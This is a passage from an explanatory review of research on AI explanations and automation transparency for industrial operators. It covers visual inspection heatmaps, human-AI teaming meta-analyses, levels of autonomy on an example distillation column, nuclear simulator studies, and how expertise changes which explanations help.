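Explanations may help mainly by making the AI's advice easier to check, which would explain these results. If inspectors see only the score of 62 for the circuit board, they have to search the whole board, and may decide that the AI is wrong if they find nothing within a few seconds. If the display also shows a red patch over connector J4, they only have to compare that connector with the reference picture to see whether the AI has flagged a real fault, such as incomplete solder, or just a speck of dust. They can do this without trusting the AI or knowing how it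 works.

Fok and Weld (2024) call this property verifiability. Their paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations rarely help people and AI perform better together than either does alone.

Process control offers few checks of this kind. Suppose an AI recommends cooking wood chips for longer and gives the current Kappa, temperature and chip moisture as its main reasons. The operator can confirm that the three readings are correct, but correct readings do not show that longer cooking is the right response. By the time the effect appears, the chips may have changed too, and the operator cannot see what would have happened without the adjustment.

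Senoner and colleagues note that heatmaps may not suit structured data, such as tables of sensor readings, and leave it to future research to test whether methods such as SHAP improve decisions there. Until someone tests this, the Siemens result is a poor argument for adding feature-importance scores to a control-room display.

Designers can still look for parts of a recommendation that an operator can check. In the invented alarm on the paper machine, the predicted risk of a web break is almost impossible to verify before the break happens. But the alarm also gives a likely cause, low vacuum in press roll 2, and a technician can inspect the pump in a few minutes. If the pump is working normally, the operator has a good reason to doubt the rest of the message.

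An explanation that is easy to check can still be useless if it repeats what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares two earlier experiments on judging texts with AI help. In one, people had to recognise deceptive writing, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations helped little there, which is unsurprising because they contained little relevant information that people had not already used. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first and then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. At Siemens, the missing information was the location of the fault.

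### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A highlight also makes it tempting to check only the marked area. Senoner and colleagues did not report separate results for heatmaps that marked the wrong area, but Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested this case in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. They simulated quality control in a chocolate factory in two laboratory experiments with 30 people each. Participants had five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one.

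Before each image, participants saw a message stating whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the experiment, they also saw a red box around the supposed fault. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control when it was wrong. They also included cases where the message correctly reported a fault but the box surrounded an intact bar.

In the second experiment, which used only hard-to-see faults, a correct box reduced errors from 32.7 to 1.9 per cent. A misplaced box increased them from 29.3 to 54.1 per cent. Eye tracking showed that participants with a misplaced box spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds with no box, and looked at the real fault in 54 per cent of cases instead of 75. Many of them apparently saw that the marked bar was fine and concluded that the whole mould was fine.

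Overall, the boxes still cut the error rate from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, because correct boxes were much more common than misplaced ones (70 against 15 in a block of 150 images). The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and were 25 years old on average, so experienced inspectors might search more thoroughly. In a plant, heatmaps could improve average results and still cause inspectors to miss one type of defect more often than they would with no heatmap, if the heatmaps consistently mark the wrong place for that defect.

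### What the wider research shows

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that the Siemens result is unusually good. They usually express effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The published test statistics imply that adding a heatmap to the score had an effect of about 1.0 for the Siemens workers, 0.5 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the online participants.

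The most direct comparison is between AI advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers that made this comparison. The meta-analysis found no significant difference in performance. People given advice with explanations performed better than people without AI, but most of that improvement may have come from the advice itself.

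*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a broader question than explanations in factories. It combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either result.

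Who was better at the task did matter. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination was better than both (g = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the analysis, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

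This may help explain the Siemens result. The factory workers knew what a good solder joint looks like, so they could use a heatmap that pointed them to a bad one. An experienced process operator may have no similar way to recognise a bad forecast.

The newest analysis is more favourable to explanations, but the evidence is indirect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Much as before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

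The explanations may not have caused this improvement. The experiments with explanations may also have had different tasks or better AI systems, and the improvement is measured against people who had no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested.

Neither analysis can settle the question for factories. The search for the earlier one ended before the Siemens results came out, and the later one covers only generative AI, so it excludes image-comparison systems like the one at Siemens. Neither paper reports what share of its experiments took place in industry. The earlier one mentions only doctors, crowdworkers and students as participants.

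### Learning from outcomes

The averages may be disappointing partly because participants rarely find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had a single session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback.

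Feedback seemed to matter a great deal when the AI gave explanations. Without feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With it, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but the uncertainty range included zero and the estimate was based on only 24 results. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so this remains a promising hypothesis.

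A difference in feedback would fit the contrast between inspection and process control. An inspector who looks at J4 on a circuit board and finds a gap in the solder learns immediately that the AI was right about that board. Over a few hundred boards, the inspector can learn what a reliable heatmap looks like and which kinds of dust or glare produce a false one. A pulp operator gets late and ambiguous feedback, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

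A mill could partly make up for this by storing every forecast with its explanation and showing both again next to the measured Kappa when it arrives. Operators could then see, for example, that the forecasts are usually good but fail after the wood changes. This would be most informative for forecasts where nobody intervened, because if the operator changed the cooking in response, a wrong forecast may mean that the correction worked.

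## How does a system's autonomy change what it must explain?

As a system becomes more autonomous, the operator has fewer decisions to make, and explanations should support the ones that remain. An operator who receives advice needs reasons they can check before acting. An operator who supervises a system that acts alone has to decide whether to step in, and needs to know the system's goal, how close the system is to its limits and what it has already changed. Little experimental evidence supports this division so far. In nuclear simulators, showing crews what the automation was doing helped them when it controlled single components, but not when an agent carried out whole procedures.

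A hypothetical distillation column separates benzene from toluene. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom of this tall vessel. Benzene boils at a lower temperature than toluene, so it leaves at the top as vapour and condenses. Part of the condensed liquid, called reflux, flows back down the column and washes toluene out of the rising vapour. More reflux and more steam give purer benzene, but too much rising vapour holds the liquid up, so the column floods and the separation fails.

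The benzene should be at least 99.5 per cent pure, but its purity has just fallen to 99.1. If the feed contains more toluene than before, more reflux and steam will help, but if the column is starting to flood, they will make the problem worse. The operator can usually tell which it is from the pressure difference between the bottom and top of the column, which rises steeply when a column floods.

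### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the column, these would be measuring the purity, working out that the feed has changed, choosing a new reflux rate and moving the valves. In this model, each stage can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so a plant may automate the analysis completely and leave every valve to the operator.

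The four steps of autonomy correspond roughly to these stages. A system that informs covers the first two, and one that recommends adds the third. A system that acts covers all four, whether or not it asks for consent first.

The stages also help locate an error. A faulty purity analyser is a problem with gathering information, while mistaking flooding for a change in the feed is a problem with analysis.

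### What the operator needs at each step

| Step | What the operator decides | What the system should explain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | What is wrong and what to do | The reading, its normal range and any doubt about the instrument | When the purity starts to fall |
| Recommends | Whether to follow the advice | Reasons the operator can check, the likeliest other cause and the expected effect | Before the operator changes anything |
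| Acts with consent | Whether to let the system go ahead | Each planned change, its size and order, and how to stop it | Before approval, and again if conditions change |
| Acts and reports | Whether to step in | Its aim, its limits, the room it has left and what it has changed | Briefly at all times, early before a handover, and in full afterwards |

A system that **informs** might display this message: "Benzene purity 99.1 per cent, minimum 99.5, falling since 13:20. Analyser calibrated this morning. No settings changed." The operator still has to find the cause, so the most useful explanation is about how reliable the reading is. As in the paper-machine alarm, the last sentence makes clear that the system is not correcting the problem.

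**Recommends.** The system proposes raising the reflux from 30 to 33 tonnes an hour and the steam from 8.4 to 9.0. It explains that the feed contains extra toluene and that flooding is unlikely because the pressure difference is normal at 25 kilopascals. The message should include this figure because the advice would be harmful if the column were flooding, and the operator can check it in seconds.

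The system should also predict something the operator can observe soon. The purity may take an hour to recover, but the pressure difference should settle at about 28 kilopascals within minutes. If it goes to 35 instead, the operator can reverse the change long before the mistake would show up in the purity. This partly solves the problem of checking advice in process control, where the final result arrives late.

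Operator support systems that diagnose faults and recommend responses, but take no action themselves, are under development for nuclear plants. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes one from Idaho National Laboratory, but leaves open how much of its logic operators will need to understand.

**Acts with consent.** The system makes the changes itself once the operator approves them. With a recommendation, the operator makes the changes by hand and can notice trouble in the pauses between them. If the pressure difference jumps after the reflux goes up, the operator will leave the steam alone. A single approval removes these pauses unless the designer puts them back. The proposal should therefore give the order of the changes and the condition under which the system will stop by itself, such as a pressure difference above 32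 kilopascals.

Consent can also go out of date. If the system calculated its plan at 13:40 and the operator approves it at 14:10, the feed may have changed again. If it has, the system should recalculate, point out what is different and ask again. In the design from *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a digital twin tests each new setting, so the operator could see the simulated result before approving. That would help less if the twin and the agent relied on the same wrong assumption about the feed.

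**Acts and reports.** A system that adjusts the column every minute makes hundreds of changes per shift, too many for anyone to read a reason for each. Good control also hides problems from the operator. Suppose the feed slowly gets worse. The system adds steam to keep the purity at 99.5 per cent, so the column appears to be running normally while the steam valve goes from 60 to 95 per cent open. Once the valve is fully open, the purity falls, and the operator takes over a column with no steam in reserve.

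An alarm on the purity would come too late, so the display should show how much room the system has left to adjust. A useful warning would come when the steam valve reaches 85 per cent: "Steam valve 85 per cent open and rising. Automatic control will probably lose the purity target in about 30 minutes. The system has increased reflux and steam 14 times since noon because of toluene in the feed." From the last sentence, the operator can infer that further increases are unlikely to work and that the next move is probably to reduce the feed.

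After the system acts, the next shift and the engineers need a record of each change, with its time, the readings behind it and the result. The record offers more protection if someone can still undo the action. An operator can reverse a steam setting, though the plant will have produced some impure benzene. Where an agent signs binding energy commitments, as in *A-CPES*, people can learn from the record but can't repair the damage.

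### When the automation is invisible

Designers sometimes prefer not to show automation at all. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency, where people work as if the technology were not there. Human-factors researchers normally use "transparency" to mean the "seeing-into" kind, which lets people observe what the automation is doing and why.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved invisible automation. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. To make the aircraft handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down when it should not have.

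The pilots could have corrected this by hand, but they had little chance of understanding what was happening. The cockpit did not show when MCAS was active, the flight manual did not mention it, and Boeing had left it out of training for pilots moving to the new model. Skraaning and colleagues trace this to a deliberate choice, since Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure and had asked the regulator to accept the omission from the manual. A later article on the same accidents, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, calls them a catastrophic failure of transparency.

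It is sometimes right for a system to act without explaining itself. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid without telling the driver how, and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid has no time for an explanation and no better way to brake each wheel. Skraaning and colleagues treat the question of when to explain as open for research. One reasonable test is whether a person has to take over when the system fails. Boeing relied on pilots to take over if MCAS malfunctioned, so pilots needed to know that it existed and when it was acting.

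On the distillation column, a fast controller that keeps the liquid level steady could probably run without the operator's attention, with an alarm in case it fails. The AI that sets the reflux and steam has to show the operator what it is doing, because the operator must take over when it can't adjust them any further.

Automation can be visible to operators without being fully understood. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish full comprehension from "attainable" comprehension, in which operators get a simplified rationale for a system that is otherwise opaque. For an AI built on a neural network, attainable comprehension is probably the most an operator can hope for. The operator may never learn how the network weighs its inputs, but can still know its target, its limits and the reading that would prove it wrong.

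### The SAT model and its weak validation

The best-known guide to what an autonomous system should display is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. Chen and colleagues developed it for people who work with independent software agents in military command and control. It has three levels, each of which adds to the one before:

1. **Goals and actions:** the system is holding the benzene at 99.5 per cent and is adding steam.
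2. **Reasoning:** it is adding steam because the feed contains more toluene, and it has ruled out flooding.
3. **Projected outcome:** the purity will recover within an hour, and the steam valve will then be 75 per cent open.

SAT's levels, like SAFE-AI's, follow the three parts of situation awareness, but SAT starts from the agent, whereas SAFE-AI starts from the operator's decisions. A designer who follows SAT alone could provide information at all three levels and still overwhelm the operator.

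Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments behind SAT in 2020 and found the evidence unconvincing. People's performance sometimes improved with more levels, as the model predicts, but not always. Trust rose clearly in some experiments and only in certain blocks of trials in others. Most effects on workload were weak or not significant. Only two of the five studies reported observations of situation awareness, which the model is named after, and one found small improvements while the other found none.

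The experiments were also hard to compare, because researchers built the levels differently. Some put information at a different level from the one the model assigns it to, or repeated it at several levels. If "level 2" means different things in two experiments, their results don't test the same model. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a control condition with no transparency, so that researchers could measure the total benefit of transparency and not only the differences between levels.

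All the applications were military. The three levels are still a reasonable checklist for the column, because there are other reasons to ask what the system is doing, why, and what will happen next. But a supplier's claim that a display "follows SAT" is not evidence that the display works.

### Nuclear crews and visible automation

The process industry has better evidence of its own. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant and its control room. These experiments are about as close to real plant work as a controlled experiment can get.

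In the first two experiments, the researchers made the automation of individual components visible, including controllers, protections, automatic programs and interlocks (devices that block an action under certain conditions). The crews performed better, and Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that the results appear to validate transparency for this kind of automation.

The third experiment used a more autonomous system, an agent that took control of the plant and worked through operating procedures while separate displays showed what it was doing. This time the researchers did not find the benefit. They advise designers to be careful about assuming that transparency works for agents as it does for components.

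One possible reason for the difference is that component automation raises small questions with definite answers. On the distillation column, an operator might open the steam valve and find that it stops at 70 per cent. Without an explanation, the operator can't tell whether the cause is a jammed valve, a bad signal or an interlock. With a label beside the valve that reads "held at 70 per cent by high-pressure interlock", the operator knows the cause and what to do next.

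With an agent, the operator faces the much larger question of whether the procedure is still right for the state of the plant. A display that shows "step 14 of 30, raising reflux" does not answer it. The operator would have to compare the procedure's assumptions with the readings, which might take as much effort as carrying out the procedure.

The separate displays may also have been a problem, because they gave the crews another place to look, away from the plant itself. Skraaning and colleagues later wrote that transparency had overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks in a 2009 simulator experiment. They cite the 2019 paper for this experiment, which was probably the third, though they do not say so.

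Another possibility is that the crews had little use for the information. When an interlock blocks a valve, the operator is in the middle of a task and has to respond, but an operator watching an agent run a procedure successfully can know exactly what it is doing and have nothing to change. Transparency might then be useful only when the agent makes a mistake.

The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. The third differed from the first two in both its type of automation and its type of display, and nobody has separated the two effects by putting the agent's information on the ordinary plant displays. For the column, it would be prudent to show the AI's changes next to the valves and readings they affect, and to keep a separate agent screen for review. This is an inference from the results and still needs testing.

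### Does more automation make failures worse?

The case for early warnings and visible limits is based on the assumption that people handle a failure worse when a machine has been doing their work. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls".

The main evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013), which combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. The paper defines this degree by how late a stage the machine takes over and how much of each stage it does. With more automation, people performed better and had less workload while the automation worked, but they performed worse and had lower situation awareness when it failed.

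Few of these experiments involved professional operators in complex settings, because few such studies existed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed crews in a nuclear simulator. The crews carried out test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

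In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The procedure system never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, while the automation went on working.
- The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values.
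- The operators' own ratings did show them feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and the study gave this little weight.
- With only eight crews in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

The first objection is the most serious. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, but the simulator study tested equipment faults that occurred while the automation was working well. If a reflux pump breaks on the distillation column, the AI may detect the fault quickly and help the operator deal with it, so more automation could improve the response. But if the purity analyser drifts and the AI adjusts the column to a false reading, the operator has to realise that the AI is wrong.

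Jamieson and Skraaning replied to the objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusion that the model lacks support in complex work. Neither side was neutral. Three of the four objectors had also written the meta-analysis, and Jamieson and Skraaning had built their approach on two decades of realistic simulator studies and doubted the predictive value of such models.

Both findings may well be right for the situations they cover. The meta-analysis shows a pattern in mostly simple tasks, and the simulator study shows that automation need not impair professional crews when the plant develops a fault. The evidence still lacks an experiment in which experienced operators supervise a highly automated plant and the automation goes wrong. Yet writers often present the trade-off as settled. Johnson (2025), for instance, describes it as clear in an argument about human-centred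 industry.

Until someone runs that experiment, designers should assume that an AI failure could catch operators unprepared, since a needless warning does little harm compared with an unprepared operator. The warning should distinguish between the two kinds of fault, because operators should trust the AI's next suggestion after "Reflux pump 2 has stopped" but doubt it after "the purity analyser disagrees with the column temperatures, so automatic control may be wrong".

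### Explaining every action as it happens

Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, tested something close to having an autonomous system comment on everything it does. They asked 44 people, most with some experience in information technology, to set up a small computer network in a simulation. Each participant connected the cables while a teammate presented as an AI configured the devices. No AI was involved, and a researcher typed the teammate's messages from a script.

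The teammate asked half the participants for permission before every action, while for the others it announced the action and went ahead. Everyone did two exercises. In one, the teammate gave little explanation, reporting only when it started and finished a task. In the other, it gave a lot, also displaying its commands and the reason for them.

Participants gave lower ratings to the teammate that explained more, both for trust (1.77 against 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, p = 0.04) and for competence (1.67 against 1.84). Autonomy did not significantly affect trust, and the effect of explanation did not differ significantly between high and low autonomy.

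These figures need considerable caution. On this scale, 1 means strong disagreement that, for example, the agent was trustworthy. Averages below 2 would therefore mean that people deeply distrusted both versions, which is odd when a researcher was playing the AI from a rehearsed script. The paper does not explain these low averages. If the researchers had accidentally recorded strong agreement as 1, the result would reverse, and more explanation would have raised trust. Nothing in the paper confirms such an error, but the low averages make it hard to rule out.

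The text also says that participants found the more autonomous teammate significantly more competent, but its own analysis gives p = 0.23, which is not significant. The extra explanation did not significantly improve people's awareness or understanding of the teammate's actions. Either the explanations added little or the task was too easy to need them. Only 14 per cent of participants asked for more explanation.

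Even if the gap of 0.19 points is real, it is small. One of the three trust questions asked whether people felt no need to monitor the agent, and displaying a teammate's commands encourages people to monitor it. In a plant, that could be a good thing. The lack of an interaction also does not show that autonomy is irrelevant to explanation, because each level of autonomy had only about 22 participants, the task carried almost no risk, and the levels differed only in whether the agent requested permission. The experiment is a reason not to assume that more explanation builds trust, but it does not establish how much a plant's systems should explain.

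The follow-up discussions are more useful. Hauptman and colleagues asked 12 of the participants to design explanations for an AI on a university's IT help team. Almost all rejected the idea that the amount of explanation should simply rise or fall with autonomy. They wanted more explanation when an action was risky, complex or new, and less when they already knew the reason for it. Several wanted the AI to act alone only when its confidence was above a set level.

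For highly autonomous work, the participants asked for written explanations that they could consult later, stored in the ticketing system where people already log their own work. They wanted this because a human would have to answer for the AI's mistakes. Hauptman and colleagues also recommend allowing more autonomy only where the system can leave such a record. On the column, that would mean entering the AI's changes in the ordinary shift log. These are the preferences of 12 people, none of them plant operators, but they fit the needs of a shift taking over a column that the AI has been running.

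Another option is to explain the system before the work begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect decision aid in a simplified ship-collision task. When the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used, people followed its advice more often and performed better. A column operator could learn in training that the AI relies on the feed analyser and doesn't account for maintenance work. The operator would then not need to read this on a screen during a busy shift. The experiment tested an aid that recommends actions, so the benefit has yet to be shown for a system that acts on its own.

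### Stepping in without switching off

An explanation of an autonomous system is of little use to an operator who can't act on it. Often the operator can only let the system run or turn it off. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues for a third option, a temporary change after which the system resumes its normal work.

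He gives the automatic brake in trucks as an example of what goes wrong without it. Cars joining a motorway can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system for a fixed time, and signalled when it was active again, would avoid this. People also put off using an emergency stop because restarting may be slow and costly.

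Herrmann orders interventions by the mental effort they take. On the distillation column, the six levels might look like this:

1. Pause the AI for 20 minutes while a technician calibrates the analyser.
2. Take over the steam by hand until a disturbance has passed.
3. Temporarily lower the limit on the pressure difference, so that the AI works more cautiously.
4. Try a different limit to find out how the AI and the column respond.
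5. Set a rule for the future, such as less steam during next week's boiler repair.
6. Change several linked systems at once, allowing for their effects on one another.

The more effort it takes to intervene, the more explanation the operator needs. Before pausing the AI, the operator only needs to know when it will resume and what it will do then, such as correcting 20 minutes of drift in one move. To change a limit, the operator has to understand what the AI uses it for. At the sixth level, the operator also needs to see how a change to the column will affect other systems, such as the AI that manages the plant's steam supply.

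The last case is becoming more relevant as plants begin to combine agents. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a Beijing conference in December 2026 held a forum on how industrial agents can work together and how to test their reliability. If two agents can change the steam, the operator needs to know which one changed it and which one will respond if the operator changes it back.

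Operators also need to know whether they are dealing with a limitation or a fault. Herrmann gives the example of a self-parking car that is about to roll over the soil around a tree. Either its camera is dirty and the driver can clean it, or its designers never taught it to avoid such places and the driver will have to step in every time. If people keep having to step in for the same reason, Herrmann says, someone should change the system permanently. For example, if a column operator cuts the steam every evening, that is evidence that the AI's model is wrong at that time of day.

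Operators can intervene to test the AI as well as to correct it. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who gets a warning that a pump is about to fail, prepares a spare and waits to see whether the pump fails. If it keeps working, the operator learns something about the warnings that no explanation could have provided. This only makes sense where a failure would be cheap and safe. Herrmann derived his levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested them in a plant.

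Ideally, operators would learn a system's limits before they run into them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design for robots in the nuclear industry that lets people ask about actions a robot has not taken. In its example, a rover measures radiation in a waste store, and an inspector asks why it can't go to a certain point. The software runs the instruction without moving the rover, finds the rule that blocks it, and answers that the point is too close to a waste drum.

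This works because the rover chooses its plans by explicit logical rules and uses machine learning only for narrower tasks such as recognising images. The explanation comes from the same rules and stored information as the decision, so nobody has to reconstruct the reason afterwards. A column controller built on a neural network could not explain its own reasoning this way, but it could still explain the fixed limits that engineers put around it, for example: "Steam cannot go above 10 tonnes an hour because the pressure difference would pass 32 kilopascals."

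Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest giving less detail in an emergency, so that the operator has more time to prevent an accident. They had not yet built the system, and they did not say how the software would recognise that an operator has no time to read. On the column, a simple solution would be to shorten the message as the limit gets closer. With 30 minutes left, the operator can read why the steam valve is nearly open, but with two minutes left, the message should start with the action, "Cut feed now", and the reasons should go in the log.

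## Do novices and experts need different explanations?

Novices and experts often need different explanations, but years of service are a poor guide to who needs what. An explanation helps when it tells people something they don't already know about the situation, and wastes their time when it repeats what they know. An operator with 20 years on a distillation column may not need a routine steam adjustment explained, but may need a full account of a fault that nobody at the plant has seen before. The evidence comes mostly from training courses, hospitals and a computer game. It explains fairly well why prior knowledge changes how useful an explanation is, but not how large the effect would be in a control room.

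### Three kinds of knowledge

Experience can mean knowledge of the process, knowledge of AI, or familiarity with the particular system, and a person can easily have one without the others. A veteran column operator is a beginner with the AI on the day the plant installs it. A data engineer hired from a software company knows what a confidence score means but has never seen a column flood.

| What the person lacks | A likely mistake | What would help |
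|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the process | Adding steam to a column that is flooding | How purity, steam and the pressure difference are connected |
| Knowledge of AI | Taking a high importance score for a cause | A short lesson on what the score means |
| Familiarity with this system | Assuming that it allows for maintenance work | A list of its inputs and known blind spots |

The operators at the copper mine and the pulp mill knew their processes well, but those who misread importance scores as causes lacked knowledge of AI. More detail about flotation would not have corrected them, and a complete account of the algorithm might not have either. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of groups of people new to AI, found that explanations meant to meet all their information needs overloaded them.

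Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that feature scores suit people who check models, while practitioners need reasons in the terms of their profession. They base this on explanation theory, interviews with six AI experts, and fieldwork with six German home-care nursing staff of varied qualifications. Similarly, at Infineon, the development engineers wanted to understand the algorithm, while the process engineers wanted to know where to look.

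Familiarity with a system is probably the quickest of the three to gain and to lose. A major software update makes everyone in the control room new to the system again.

### The expertise reversal effect

Guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who know more. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) named this phenomenon in *The expertise reversal effect*. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) attributes it to working memory, which can handle very little new information at once.

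A beginner looking at a wiring diagram sees dozens of separate symbols, and a text that explains them saves a long search. An experienced electrician recognises the whole circuit as one familiar unit. If text beside the diagram describes the same circuit, the electrician has to use attention to read it and match it against what they already know, without learning anything new.

In a 1998 experiment that Kalyuga reviews, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with or without embedded explanations. The researchers then trained the same people intensively and compared the two formats again at later stages. The explanations improved beginners' fault-finding by 1.89 standard deviations, a very large effect, but worsened it by 0.88 after the training. The early comparison included only 17 people and the later one 30, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. However, many other studies in the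 review show the same reversal, or at least a benefit that shrinks as people learn.

Kalyuga uses "expert" to mean someone who is fluent in a specific kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. An operator can therefore be an expert at changing paper grades and a beginner at diagnosing web breaks. A plant that sets the amount of explanation by seniority would give this operator the wrong amount for one of the two tasks. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* similarly advises teachers to assess the stage a learner has reached rather than go by their year of study.

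The harm also depends on whether people can avoid the redundant material. Text embedded in a diagram is hard to ignore. An explanation that appears only when the operator asks for it should burden an expert much less, which is one argument for interfaces that adapt to the user.

These experiments measured how well people learned from teaching materials, but an explanation on a factory screen serves a different purpose. The Siemens heatmap helped both workers with almost 14 years of experience and online participants with none. It was not redundant for anyone, because even the most experienced inspector could not otherwise know where on the board the AI had found a difference.

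### A robot partner in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, compared novices and experts as they worked with a machine. In the building game Minecraft, a person and a software-controlled robot had to build a four-level house from 89 objects. The robot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build the house.

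The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation, though people could always see the game from the robot's viewpoint. The second added a short status phrase describing what the robot had decided to do. The third showed the full decision tree behind the robot's choice, with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the game stopped and they answered questions about what was happening, how the robot made its decisions and what it would do next. Both types of explanation improved people's understanding of the robot's decisions, but only the decision tree made them better at predicting its behaviour. Neither helped them perceive the current situation, probably because the game screens already showed it.

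The decision tree was the best display judging by these answers alone. The second experiment measured how long people took to build the house, and the result was quite different. Thirty people aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, first built the house alone and then built it three times with the robot, once with each display, in random order. The solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

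Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but they lost this advantage with the full tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guesses about what they were doing than when it showed only the robot's decisions.

Each tree was small, with two levels of questions and four possible outcomes, though the robot's own tree changed over five phases of the build. Paleja and colleagues conclude from the building times that the tree overloaded the novices and that the explanations distracted the experts. Participants also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, but the main results include no significant difference.

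Both groups rated the robot as more intelligent when it came with a decision tree than when it came without explanations. A plant that asked its most skilled operators which display they preferred might therefore choose one that slows them down.

These results are tentative because the groups were small and the researchers separated experts from novices after looking at the data. The "novices" also already knew the controls. Everyone was new to the robot, so the experiment can't show whether the experts would have stopped losing time after a few weeks. Paleja and colleagues had also tuned the robot to be highly cooperative, so experts who could guess what it would do had little to gain from reading about it. The explanation might have been worth the delay if the robot had sometimes done the wrong thing.

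### What clinicians asked for

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found a similar difference in what people said they wanted. They interviewed 16 US workers for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs that an AI system scheduled or steered, such as restaurant-chain crew work. None worked in a factory. All had used their system for at least three months and demonstrated it to the interviewer at their workplace. The researchers sorted the statements into 102 categories, and a second person independently coded a subset, with high agreement.

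In the healthcare interviews, experts wanted brief signals that quickly supported or challenged a judgement they had already made, while less experienced people needed longer explanations that taught them how to think through a case. The existing tools treated everyone alike. "Right now, it's all the same," said a 46-year-old radiologist, who went on to design one explanation for experts and another for trainees.

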